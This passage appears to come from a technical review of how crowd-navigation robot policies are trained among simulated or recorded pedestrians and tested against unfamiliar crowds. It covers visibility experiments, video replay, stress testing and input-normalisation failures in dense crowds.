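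A robot trained while invisible to the simulated people makes detours around people who would have let it through. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) trained Yao and colleagues' method both with an invisible robot and among people who reacted to it, in a slightly different version of the 12 m room. Among people who all reacted to the robot, the policy trained with an invisible robot succeeded every time and travelled 16.19 m on average, while the policy trained among reactive people succeeded in 99.2% of episodes and travelled 10.66 m. The first policy therefore drove 52% farther, or about 690 m extra for every failed crossing it avoided.

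The extra distance is reasonable in a hospital, but it adds up for a robot that makes hundreds of trips a day. Training among a mixture of people can reduce it. Santjoko and colleagues tested policies in five kinds of crowd: all reactive, none reactive, a random half reactive, reactive and non-reactive people in separate areas, and people who switched at random. Training across all five kept success above 90% in each. The percentages they report imply an average path of about 14.6 m, compared with 16.2 m for the cautious policy.

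Santjoko and colleagues shortened it further, to 13.5 m, by having the robot estimate who was reacting. They trained a cautious policy with weights θ₀ and froze it. Then they learned a correction Δθ that makes the policy behave as it should in a reactive crowd, and applied a fraction κ of it at each step:

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + \kappa_t\,\Delta\theta$$

A second network uses each person's movements to estimate the probability that they are reacting to the robot. The fraction κ is a weighted average of these probabilities, with more weight on people who are close and ahead. Suppose the robot's sensors reach 5 m, and two people are directly ahead, one at 2 m with a probability of 0.2 and one at 4 m with a probability of 0.9. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so κ is about 0.38 and the robot stays closer to its cautious behaviour.

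This result fits the view that the underlying problem is a false belief about people, but does not prove it, because the correction and the cautious policy came from separate training. The method also depends on the network's estimates. In crowds where nobody reacted, the network wrongly classified 12.6% of its observations as people reacting, and the robot collided in 4.48% of episodes. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the network's balanced accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

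Shen and colleagues trained their transformer policy with a curriculum in which simulated people become less likely to respond to the robot. Each person has their own probability of responding when the robot is in view. The average starts at 0.8 and drops a step whenever the robot's success rate is high enough, until nobody responds. The policy isn't told who is responding and has to infer it from people's movements. In crowds of 20, it collided in 1% of episodes when the average probability was 0.7, 3% when it was 0.5, 6% when it was 0.3, and 5% when nobody responded.

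For a site where nobody has measured how people react to robots, the invisible setting is still the safer default, because its errors delay the robot, whereas training among cooperative people leads to errors that cause collisions.

### Recorded people

Programmed people can be made to ignore the robot, but their movement is still artificial, whereas recordings preserve real speeds, crossings and hesitations. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from 44 walking-tour videos, filmed in 29 cities by people strolling with a camera. They used different cities for training and testing. The training videos total 33.8 hours, cut into 6,075 clips of 20 seconds with about 91,000 pedestrian tracks.

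For each clip, existing vision networks estimate the distance to every point in the image, the camera's path, which ground is walkable and where each pedestrian is. The result is a flat map with moving dots, which is all the policy observes. Because the simulator doesn't need to render images, it runs about 1,000 steps a second on one graphics card. During training, each pedestrian repeats the path and timing from the video. The robot starts near the camera's position and can go anywhere, and its goal is about 15 m along the camera's route. It earns 5 points for arriving and 0.5 for every metre of progress, and loses 5 for a collision.

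After 100 million steps of PPO, the policy reached its goal in 92.6% of 2,155 test clips. It hit a pedestrian in 3.7% and an obstacle in 1.9%, and ran out of time in the rest. These rates are useful for comparing policies, but they do not translate directly into collision rates on a street. By the simulator's criteria, the people holding the cameras would have failed in 28% of the clips, mostly by hitting pedestrians. The simulated robot's 70 by 50 cm footprint and errors in reconstructing the scene probably account for much of that failure rate.

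Wang and colleagues varied the training in shorter runs of 30 million steps. The policy succeeded in 81.8% of test clips when trained with a quarter of the videos, 88.2% with half, and 91.4% with all of them, which is the standard setup. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 13.5% with a quarter of the videos to 5.0% with half and 4.4% with all, so most of the reduction came from the first doubling.

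They also trained a policy to imitate the camera holders' movements, without trial and error. It succeeded in only 55.3% of clips and hit pedestrians in 32.1%. Its training data covers only situations the camera holders got into, so once a small error takes it off the recorded path, it has no examples of how to recover. Trial and error supplies those examples, because the robot makes mistakes and trains on what follows. Starting with imitation and continuing with PPO gave a 90.0% success rate, slightly worse than PPO alone.

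Replay can also teach a policy something false about where it can drive. The camera never saw most of the ground around it, and the simulator treats unseen ground as free. The policy drove 15.2% of its distance over unseen ground, compared with 11.2% for the camera holders. When Wang and colleagues marked unseen ground and penalised driving on it, the share fell only from 14.4% to 12.7% in the shorter runs, and success dropped to 87.4%.

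### Replay against people who react

Wang and colleagues trained two more policies in the same scenes, but with people who react to the robot, to find out whether replay loses something important. For the first policy, a social-force model steered people toward their recorded paths and away from the robot and one another. For the second, a network called Trajectron++ moved each person by predicting their next 1.2 seconds of movement from up to 2.8 seconds of their past movement and from the agents around them, including the robot. Wang and colleagues trained the network on their own videos because the published version worked poorly on that footage.

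They tested all three policies with each kind of people, then tested longer-trained versions in Arena, an independent simulator with photorealistic streets. In each of 160 scenarios, the robot had to travel about 20 m among up to 14 people, and any contact ended the attempt. The table gives success rates, with pedestrian collision rates in brackets.

| Trained among | Replayed people | Social-force people | Trajectron++ people | Arena |
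|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed people | 91.4% (4.4%) | 93.4% (1.8%) | 91.9% (4.1%) | 81.2% (13.8%) |
| Social-force people | 75.6% (21.1%) | 88.7% (7.6%) | 75.5% (21.8%) | 58.1% (39.4%) |
| Trajectron++ people | 90.0% (5.7%) | 93.3% (2.3%) | 91.3% (5.2%) | 70.0% (20.0%) |

The policy trained on replayed people did best in every column. In Arena it also beat three published policies, the best of which reached 75.0%.

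The policy trained among social-force people did worst in Arena, even though Arena's people also follow a social force model. The two versions of the model may have different settings, but that can't fully explain the result, because the policy also did worst among the social-force people it had trained with, hitting them about four times as often as the replay policy did.

The visibility experiment showed the same pattern, probably for the same reason. Social-force people move away as the robot approaches, so a policy can learn to drive at a narrow gap and rely on them to widen it. The reward allows this: by the earlier formula, with 4 m to go, it is worthwhile to run a risk of about 13% to save 2.5 seconds. When choosing a pedestrian model, how much of the avoiding the simulated people leave to the robot therefore seems to matter more than whether they follow the same rule as the people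 it will meet.

Trajectron++ people also react, yet the policy trained among them nearly matched the one trained with replay in the first three columns. They may give way less, since the network learned from pedestrians passing a person with a camera and mostly continues what each one was doing. In Arena this policy fell 11 points behind. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned predictor smooths out rare behaviour and that its errors build up as it uses its own predictions as input. A policy trained among such people could learn to act as if nobody stops suddenly or turns back.

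The gap between replay and Trajectron++ in Arena is less certain than the gap between replay and social force. With 160 scenarios, the 95% intervals for replay (74.5–86.5%) and Trajectron++ (62.5–76.6%) overlap slightly. Wang and colleagues also report only one policy of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training. But the replay policy also outperformed the Trajectron++ policy on a real robot.

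### What a robot cannot learn from people who never react

Replayed people can't respond to the robot, because it wasn't there when they were recorded. If it blocks their way, they walk straight into it. But the policy trained on replay was the safest in the cross-tests even among people who did react, so this is a weak objection to replay as far as collisions are concerned.

Replay may still involve cooperation. The pedestrians in the videos were making way for the person with the camera, and the robot starts and finishes near that person's route, so it may be driving through space that people had cleared for someone else. Arena is the better test because nobody there had cleared a path in advance. The replay policy collided with pedestrians about three times as often there, but Arena differs from the videos in many other ways, so the cleared space may explain little of the increase.

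Replay also gives the robot no reason to communicate. Two people who meet on a pavement sometimes step to the same side repeatedly, which researchers call the sidewalk salsa. A person can end it by moving clearly to one side early on, but a robot gains nothing from such a signal if the other person's path is fixed. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) trained a robot on a simulated pavement 2.5 m wide with a pedestrian model that responds to the robot's movements. Training began with an empty pavement, added a stationary pedestrian after 1,000 episodes and a responsive one after 2,000. After 12,000 episodes, the robot had learned to give useful cues about where it was going. This was a proof of concept with one simulated pedestrian, but the robot could not have learned this behaviour from replay or from pedestrians that could not see it.

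The same limitation matters in dense crowds. In a replayed crowd, Trautman's row of people walking shoulder to shoulder never opens to let the robot through, so the robot can learn only to go around it or wait. The videos averaged 2.5 tracked pedestrians per frame, and more than a quarter of frames had none, so situations like this were probably rare in training.

### Large simulators with full bodies

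All the simulated people described so far are discs or dots. NavIsaacLab, the simulator that Xia and colleagues built, gives them bodies with 24 powered joints and places them in detailed homes, shops and stations. A diffusion model, trained on recorded pedestrians, plans each person's path for the next five seconds. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, moves the joints to follow that path. During training, it received extra reward when a discriminator network could not distinguish its movements from motion-capture recordings of real people.

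The simulated bodies are meant to let a robot use cues that HEIGHT leaves out, such as gait. NavIsaacLab's sample policy uses camera images to estimate which way each person's body is facing, and from this predicts where they will go.

Xia and colleagues tested the simulated people in eight scenes with 3 to 15 pedestrians. The people completed 88.7% of their walks when the diffusion model planned the paths and 74.2% when the social force model did, with the same network moving the joints in both cases. The diffusion model also reduced collisions between agents from 17.2% to 7.8% and falls from 5.0% to 1.1%. The simulated bodies covered 92% of the pose types in the motion-capture data, compared with 34% for the animated people supplied with the underlying software.

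The remaining errors could mislead a policy. A robot trained in this simulator will sometimes see people bump into one another or fall over for no reason. Body direction may also be a less reliable guide to where someone is heading than it is in the simulator, because simulated bodies follow a path that is set first, whereas a real person may turn to look at a shop window while walking straight ahead.

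Realistic simulation is also slow. With 64 pedestrians at once, NavIsaacLab computes about 175 individual pedestrian steps a second on one graphics card, without any robots. Wang and colleagues' simulator runs about 1,000 steps a second, each covering a robot and its whole recorded crowd. Xia and colleagues do not compare the collision rates of robots trained among their full-bodied people with those of robots trained among simpler ones, so no one has yet measured whether the extra realism makes a robot safer.

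## Testing it on crowds that differ from the training crowd

Every pedestrian model leaves something out, so designers need to test a finished policy among people who move differently from those it trained with. For years, few researchers did this. Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023) point out in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation* that SARL's designers tested it in the same five-person circle crossing they had used for training. When Sigal and colleagues tested SARL and two older policies in larger or more crowded scenes, the success rates of all three dropped significantly.

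Easy tests can also make a careless robot look good. *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a "blind" robot, which drives straight at its goal, can beat state-of-the-art methods in simulation. The paper attributes this to common assumptions, such as uniform and overly submissive people and scenes without walls.

### Changing one factor at a time

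A test that avoids these problems goes like this:

1. Fix the policy. Nobody retrains it, tunes it or picks among saved versions of it after seeing the new crowds.
2. Measure it under training conditions, to have a reference.
3. Change one factor and leave everything else alone. The factor can be how fast people walk, which rule they follow, whether they keep together in groups, whether they react to the robot, or how the place is laid out.
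4. Repeat each test over several training seeds and test seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. The training seed determines the network's starting weights and its practice crowds, and the test seed determines the test rooms.
5. Report collisions with people, collisions with obstacles and timeouts separately for each condition.
6. Put a few simple robots through the same tests, including a blind one. If the blind robot does well, the test is too easy.

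Changing one factor at a time helps to explain why a policy fails. In *SNAP* (2026), raising the number of pedestrians from 10 to 16 lowered a policy's success rate from 82.0% to 73.2%, and making 13 pedestrians walk faster lowered it much more. The policy's input covers only a 5 m square around the robot, so a fast walker reaches the robot almost as soon as they enter that square. Covering a larger area would probably help this robot more than training in larger crowds, but a test that changed crowd size and walking speed together would not have shown this.

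Some failures occur only when several factors combine. The person-following policy in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* was most likely to fail when crowds were both dense and fast, or when people turned suddenly or moved in tight groups. After the single-factor tests, it makes sense to test the combinations likely at the robot's future site.

*TASC* (2026), a study of service robots, illustrates why outcomes should be reported separately. It compares a policy trained with exactly seven pedestrians with one trained in crowds of varying size. In a test with five pedestrians, the varied-crowd policy succeeded in 93.4% of episodes and the fixed-crowd policy in 89.3%, because the fixed-crowd policy hit walls three times as often. But the varied-crowd policy hit pedestrians in 4.5% of episodes, compared with 3.5% for the fixed-crowd policy. Someone who looked only at success would pick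 the policy that hit more people. The study trained the fixed-crowd policy only once, so the one-point difference in pedestrian collisions could be luck.

A drop under new conditions also mixes two things, because the new crowd may simply be harder for any robot. Training a second policy in the new crowd separates them. Write C for the collision rate, and call the original policy and crowd "old" and the retrained policy and changed crowd "new":

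$$C_{new}(\pi_{old}) - C_{old}(\pi_{old}) = \big[C_{new}(\pi_{new}) - C_{old}(\pi_{old})\big] + \big[C_{new}(\pi_{old}) - C_{new}(\pi_{new})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much harder the new crowd is for a policy that has practised in it. The second measures how much worse a policy does because it practised in a different crowd. In the visibility experiment, policies trained among people who avoided the robot collided in 0.93% of episodes with those people and 49.52% with people who didn't react to it. Policies trained in the unreactive crowd collided in 2.93% of episodes with that same crowd. The harder crowd therefore accounts for 2.0 of the 48.6 percentage points by which the collision rate rose, and training in a different crowd accounts for the other 46.6.

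### Faster people, a different walking rule and groups

Yao and colleagues tested five existing methods in three changed versions of the 12 m room. In the first, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. In the second, everyone followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, people walked in tight groups. Two of the methods are learned policies. The other three are the social force model, ORCA and model-predictive control (MPC), a programmed planner that uses people's predicted paths to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again.

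Each model ran 1,250 episodes per condition, spread over five test seeds, and the results for the learned policies are averages over three training seeds. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets. The remaining episodes timed out.

| Steering method | As in training | Some fast walkers | Social-force people | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 15.6% (21.4%) | 12.2% (19.1%) | 12.1% (6.7%) | 2.6% (97.4%) |
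| ORCA | 67.8% (27.5%) | 60.3% (35.0%) | 92.6% (4.9%) | 49.4% (46.7%) |
| MPC | 73.8% (25.5%) | 49.8% (49.8%) | 89.8% (10.0%) | 69.1% (29.8%) |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% (10.9%) | 69.7% (30.3%) | 91.3% (8.7%) | 75.7% (24.3%) |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% (13.8%) | 73.2% (26.7%) | 92.5% (7.5%) | 81.8% (18.1%) |

**Fast walkers** nearly tripled SafeCrowdNav's collision rate and nearly doubled CrowdNav++'s. Learned policies are not the only ones sensitive to speed, since MPC, which involves no training, lost 24 percentage points of success, more than either learned policy. Part of the cause is that faster people leave any robot less time to react. Suppose a robot with a 5 m sensor range and a person move straight towards each other, the robot at 1 m/s. If the person also moves at 1 m/s, they collide 2.2 seconds after the person comes into range, which gives the robot time for about nine commands. If the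 person moves at 2 m/s, they collide after 1.5 seconds, which gives it time for about six.

The crowd is harder, but collision rates of 27% or 30% are avoidable. Yao and colleagues' own method, which also had not trained among fast walkers, collided in about 13% of these episodes.

A speed of 2 m/s is fast for a pedestrian. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* used a milder version of the test, in which 15% of people walked briskly, at 1.4 to 1.7 m/s. But the training crowd is more unusual than the test crowd, because nobody in it walks faster than 1 m/s. Helbing and Molnár gave their pedestrians a mean desired speed of 1.34 m/s. By that figure, most people in a real building would want to walk faster than anyone in the training crowd.

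**Social-force people** made the task easier for four of the five robots, because their gentler turns and wider spacing leave larger gaps that last longer. A policy that does well with unfamiliar people may therefore have met an easier crowd than the one it trained in. The methods were also harder to tell apart in this crowd. ORCA trailed CrowdNav++ by 18 points in the training crowd but matched it here.

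The social force robot was the exception. It collided less than a third as often as in the original crowd, but it ran out of time in 81% of episodes, so its success rate fell.

Every method did worse with **groups**. Companions walk too close together for the robot to pass between them, so it has to go around a wide moving obstacle that it never met in training. CrowdNav++ seems to cope best of the five, but its standard deviation across training seeds was 15 points. Two runs at about 91% and one at about 64% would produce such figures. Random variation in the 1,250 test rooms moves a rate near 80% by only about one point, so more test episodes would not have narrowed the spread. The three policies had learned different ways of handling people despite sharing the same code and training crowd, and the differences showed up only in tests with groups. Anyone who trains a single policy and tests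 it only in the training crowd could end up with the bad one without noticing.

The methods have different weak points. MPC lost the most points to speed and less than 5 to groups, while ORCA lost 7.5 to speed and 18.4 to groups. A single robustness score would hide this difference, and the choice of robot depends on which change is expected at the site.

Changing whether people react to the robot can reverse the ranking of methods. Santjoko and colleagues tested existing methods with a robot 60 cm across, 20 cm wider than the one in Yao and colleagues' room. Among people who reacted to the robot, ORCA collided in 0.7% of episodes and CrowdNav++ in 5.4%. When nobody reacted, ORCA's rate rose to 29.2% and CrowdNav++'s to 20.8%. The rate for BRNE, a planner that also expects people to do some of the avoiding, rose from 2.4% to 76.0%. That was a larger rise than for the policies trained among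 cooperative people in the visibility experiment, although BRNE's reliance on cooperation was programmed by hand rather than learned.

### Published policies in an unfamiliar simulator

These tests all keep the robot in an open square room. Wang and colleagues also changed the setting. They ran three published policies in Arena, the simulator with photorealistic streets where they tested their own, using the original designers' saved network weights without further training. The three policies were HEIGHT; CrowdSurfer, which combines a learned path generator with an optimiser; and AttnGraph, another name for CrowdNav++. The table shows how the 160 scenarios ended for each.

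| Policy | Success | Hit a pedestrian | Hit a wall | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIGHT | 75.0% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| CrowdSurfer | 42.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| AttnGraph (CrowdNav++) | 35.0% | 11.2% | 34.4% | 19.4% |

AttnGraph's policy succeeded in 86% of crossings in the open room but only 35% on Arena's streets, mainly because of walls. Its network receives a list of people and has no input for walls. In Arena, the policy followed intermediate goals from a planner with a map, which should have kept it clear of walls as long as it stayed on the planned route. But when it moved aside for a pedestrian, it could not detect nearby walls.

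AttnGraph has the lowest pedestrian collision rate of the three, but once a robot hits a wall, it can no longer hit a person. Of the 74 episodes in which AttnGraph either reached the goal or hit a pedestrian, 18 (24%) ended in a pedestrian collision. The corresponding shares are 21% for HEIGHT and 53% for CrowdSurfer, so AttnGraph was probably no safer around people than HEIGHT. AttnGraph succeeded in 37.1% of the scenarios with 10 to 14 pedestrians, about the same as its overall rate, so crowding was not its main difficulty.

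Wang and colleagues gave every policy the pedestrians' true positions, so no policy failed because it detected people poorly. All three published policies had the planner's route, and HEIGHT and CrowdSurfer also had a laser scanner that covered every direction. Wang and colleagues' own policy had a forward-facing camera and no map, and it succeeded in 81.2% of scenarios. Its advantage over HEIGHT can't come from having more information.

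It could come from the training scenes, however. Wang and colleagues trained on videos of city streets, and Arena's test scenes are also streets. AttnGraph was trained in an empty room, for a robot that can move in any direction, while Arena's robot has to turn before it can drive sideways. The results are a fair guide for someone choosing a ready-made policy for a street, who has to take each one with its inputs and training history. But ranking the network designs would require training them all in the same scenes, with the same inputs and robot body.

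### Searching for failures

Tests like these count failures in randomly drawn scenes, most of which the robot handles easily. A situation that arises once in 100,000 crossings has about a 99% chance of never appearing in 1,250 test episodes. Failures also tend to cluster. When Wang and colleagues tested their policy on 2,155 clips from new videos, 46 of its 159 failures came from an evening walk in Paris and a shopping street in Zurich with trams and cyclists.

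Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. It swaps the roles of robot and crowd, so that the finished policy becomes a fixed part of the simulator and a search algorithm controls the disturbances. At each step t the algorithm chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a change in someone's walking direction or an error in a sensor reading. It looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a collision:

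$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a collision by step } T$$

Here p is a model of how likely each disturbance is in situation sₜ. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The search can use reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every improbable disturbance and a large one for ending an episode without a collision. Engineers first applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

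Suppose, for example, that a person walking past the robot would hit it if they ended up moving sideways at 0.8 m/s, and that the model draws each quarter-second change in sideways speed from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Making the whole change in one step takes eight standard deviations, which is e⁻³² times (about 1 in 80 trillion) as likely as walking straight on. Spreading it over eight steps of 0.1 m/s is e⁻⁴ times (about 1 in 55) as likely. The search will therefore find the person who drifts into the robot's path rather than the one who lunges. The drifting person is also more useful to the designer, because the robot had two seconds to respond.

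The method has two known weaknesses. It tends to find collisions that no robot could have avoided, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly.

Unavoidable collisions are easy to produce. If a person of radius 0.4 m walks at 2 m/s and turns towards the robot when their centres are 1 m apart, they touch it 0.2 seconds later, before it can issue its next command. To identify such collisions, testers can replay the person's path and check whether any sequence of commands within the robot's speed limit would have avoided the collision. If none would have, the collision is weak evidence about the policy. Finding such a sequence does not prove that the robot was at fault, because the check uses hindsight that the robot did not have.

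To avoid repetition, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) uses a quality diversity search, which sorts scenarios into categories, for example by walking speed and corridor width, and keeps the hardest one it finds in each. In its example, a robot arm that helps people cook passes a user study, but in a home where the stove is far from the sink, it reaches its torque limit and drops a pot of boiling water. Nobody in this example behaves oddly, so a search that varied only people's behaviour would have missed the failure.

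Another way to choose test scenes is to use a language model. *SocRATES* (2024) uses one to write encounters between people and a robot for a location the user specifies. This method draws on common sense about what happens in, say, a hospital corridor, but it does not search for the robot's weak points.

A designer can also train an adversarial pedestrian by rewarding it when the robot collides. The robot in the 12 m room has a top speed of 1 m/s, so anyone walking at a normal pace can catch it, and an adversary without limits would learn to chase it. This would happen whatever policy the robot used, so the collisions wouldn't show which policies are safer. Tight limits on the adversary's speed and turning make the test more informative, but the choice of limits determines which failures it can find.

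### Whether people would behave that way

A failure found by search or by changing the crowd is worth fixing only if real people might cause it. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated pedestrians' movements on descriptions of people. It uses a fixed set of populations and does not search for the worst one. The researchers gave 600 synthetic personas, with details such as patience, mobility and time pressure, to the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash and asked how each would respond to a robot in eight standard encounters. A formula turned the answers into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian, including a preferred speed between 0.6 and 1.8 m/s, a clearance from the robot between 0.3 and 1.2 m, and a reaction delay between 0.15 and 1.2 seconds.

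They then replayed 312 episodes on pavements, at crossings and in bottlenecks with each combination of eight populations and three programmed robots, 7,488 runs in total. The "reactive" robot turns only when a conflict is close, the "early yielding" robot pulls aside and waits, and the third uses ORCA. They also ran each crowd without a robot to measure how much the robot delayed each person.

The early yielding robot collided with pedestrians in 5.4% of runs, more than twice as often as the reactive robot (2.6%) and the ORCA robot (2.1%). Pulling aside takes time and space, and a narrow pavement may have no space to spare. The ORCA robot delayed people least, by 0.65 seconds on average, but it hit walls or other fixed objects in 7.1% of runs.

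In their most controlled comparison, Tan and colleagues took 202 personas who were in little or no hurry and changed one field to give them a deadline. This reversed 8.6% of the rankings between pairs of robots when they were ranked by the robot's travel time, and 22.4% when they were ranked by the average delay to pedestrians. Hurried people lost less time to the reactive and ORCA robots and more to the early yielding one. A test that records only the robot's performance would miss most of this effect, and a robot that suits an unhurried crowd may not suit a hurried one.

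Each of these pedestrians is believable, since people do walk at such speeds and keep such distances, but it is less clear that the populations are realistic. The deadline changed at least one answer for 201 of the 202 personas, and real people probably respond less uniformly. The size of the effect also depends on the simulator. In a smaller set of scenes, rankings by average delay reversed in 10.5% of cases with one model of walking and 35.2% with another. The study is good evidence that a robot's burden on people depends on who they are, but weak evidence about how often any particular failure would occur. It also did not test any learned policies.

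Reports from real trials suggest that the range of plausible behaviour is wide. *Ratatouille* (2025), a policy that learned by imitation, controlled a robot in a public food court at lunchtime, and one of the robot's collisions happened when a person abruptly jumped in front of it. The bell curve in the example above would have rated such a jump as practically impossible, so a stress test using that model would never have proposed it. The probabilities need to come from recordings that include rare and sudden movements. Ignoring the robot is also ordinary behaviour. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) justifies testing with an invisible robot by arguing that people often overlook small robots.

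Some people, including children and bored adults, will behave like the adversary. *RESONATE* (2026), a set of test scenarios for service robots among real people, includes a "curious person" who chases the robot and tries to block its path. A robot slower than its pursuer cannot always avoid contact, so this scenario needs its own pass criterion, such as having stopped or nearly stopped by the time the person reaches it. Averaging its results with those from ordinary crossings would make the collision rate depend mainly on how many pursuers the tester included.

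## Keeping it safe when the crowd is denser than in training

A policy can fail simply because there are more people than in training, even if they walk at the same speeds and follow the same rule. Zhou and colleagues trained the CrowdNav++ network separately in two crowds that ignored the robot: five people on a circle of radius 4 m (about 0.10 people per m²) and 20 people on a circle of radius 6 m (about 0.18 people per m²). They tested both policies in both crowds. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets.

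| | Tested with 5 people | Tested with 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with 5 people** | 92.9% (6.6%) | 68.0% (31.2%) |
| **Trained with 20 people** | 96.3% (3.7%) | 87.0% (12.9%) |

The collision rate of the policy trained with five people rose by 24.6 percentage points in the larger crowd. By the same subtraction as in the visibility experiment, 6.3 of those points are due to the larger crowd being harder and 18.3 to training in the sparser one.

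Denser crowds are harder to cross partly because more people are close to the robot. At a density of ρ people per m², about ρπr² people are within a distance r of it. In the 12 m room, that is 0.4 people within a metre. At 2.3 people per m², it is about seven, and a robot that moves aside for one of them is likely to move into the path of another. Extra people can also make a policy fail by changing its inputs, even when they make the crossing hardly any harder.

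### Input slots that were empty throughout training

Many policy networks have a fixed number of inputs. The designer reserves a slot for each person the robot might meet, with two numbers for relative position and two for relative velocity. Slots without a person hold a constant, called padding, that stands for someone far away. A normaliser then rescales every input so that all of them have similar ranges. Zhang and colleagues give VecNormalize as a standard example. It belongs to a popular library of learning algorithms, and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* contains its formula:

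$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that input during training, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero.

Suppose the robot never trains with more than 16 people and the padding value is 10. Slot 17 then holds 10 at every step of training, so its mean is 10, its variance is close to 0, and its normalised value is 0. When a 17th person arrives and the slot's first number changes to 2, the normalised value becomes (2 − 10)/0.0001 = −80,000. In a slot that people often occupied during training, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the normalised value would be (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2.

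The normaliser in Gymnasium, another common library, would pass the −80,000 to the network. VecNormalize by default clips its output to between −10 and 10, so the network would receive −10. Clipping keeps the number from outweighing the other inputs, but it also erases the person's position, because a raw value of 0.5 also comes out as −10. The network also couldn't have learned what this input means, because its value was 0 throughout training. The weights attached to it therefore had no effect on the output, which gave training no basis for adjusting them from their random starting values.

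Gymnasium's normaliser can keep updating its mean and variance after training, but this helps slowly. After 12 million training steps, slot 17 would have to hold values near 2 for about 120,000 more steps before the normaliser converted them to −10 without clipping. Updating the normaliser would also leave the weights for that slot untrained.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by filling slots only up to a fixed cap. They sort people by distance, put the nearest in the first slot, and leave every slot beyond the cap as padding in both training and testing. To see what each step contributes, they removed the cap and the sorting in turn. They had trained the robot with 11 to 16 people. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

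| People in the test | 11 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap and sorting** | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| **Sorting, no cap** | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| **Cap, no sorting** | 39.0% | 27.0% | 24.4% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| **Neither** | 39.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Without the cap, the policy failed in about three-quarters of episodes when the crowd had just one more person than the training maximum. The crowd itself can't be the cause, since the capped policy succeeded in 94.0% of episodes with the same number of people. Up to 15 people, the results with and without the cap are identical, as expected if the cap matters only once slot 17 fills.

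The 25.4% is an average over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points. That is about five times the spread that chance alone would produce in batches of 100 episodes. The extra spread could come from the initial weights, which differ between training runs.

Sorting people by distance matters at every density. Without it, the same input slot can hold a near person in one situation and a distant one in another, so the network can't learn how urgently to respond to the person in that slot.

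A capped policy leaves out the most distant people, so Zhang and colleagues add summary numbers about the whole crowd, including its size. These also go beyond their training range, but only moderately. If crowds of 11 to 16 were equally common in training, a crowd of 21 is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is unusual but far less extreme than −80,000. Developers can check for this failure before testing a policy by listing every input whose variance in training was close to zero and asking what could change it on site.

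### Whether distant people dilute attention

Attention networks such as SARL don't need padding, because their weighted sum works for any number of people. But Zhang and colleagues argue that as the crowd grows, many distant people together take weight away from the few who matter.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores of n items all lie within a range of width δ, the standard attention formula gives no item a weight above e^δ/n. Every weight therefore approaches zero as n grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. It put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

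How much a larger crowd dilutes a robot's attention depends on how far one person's score stands out. Suppose the person about to cross the robot's path has a score of 2 and everyone else has 0. That person gets 33% of the weight in a crowd of 16 and 27% in a crowd of 21. With a score of 4, the shares are 78% and 73%. Five extra people therefore dilute attention only slightly, which seems too little to make a good policy collapse. Going from 5 people to 20 reduces the share more, from 65% to 28% with a score of 2, so dilution may have contributed to the failures that Zhou and colleagues found. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues reported attention weights, so dilution remains a plausible explanation that no one has tested on these policies.

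### How well the capped policy copes with 21 people

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used a 3 m by 3 m arena. They trained with 11 to 16 people, or 1.2 to 1.8 people per m², and tested with 21, or 2.3 per m². By their count, most earlier learned policies had been tested at only about 0.1 people per m². The robot and the people started at random places with random goals, and the robot had 100 steps to reach its goal. They ran each method for 500 episodes at each crowd size. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

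| Steering method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' policy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| Recurrent network with the same inputs | 91.2% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| Social force model | 42.6% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| DS-RNN | 43.6% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
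| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 16.6% | 9.8% |

The policy uses a plain network without attention or memory. The robot stood still less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density, so it did not stay safe by freezing. ORCA nearly matched the policy with 11 people but fell 11.6 points behind with 21, even though it received everyone's exact position and velocity.

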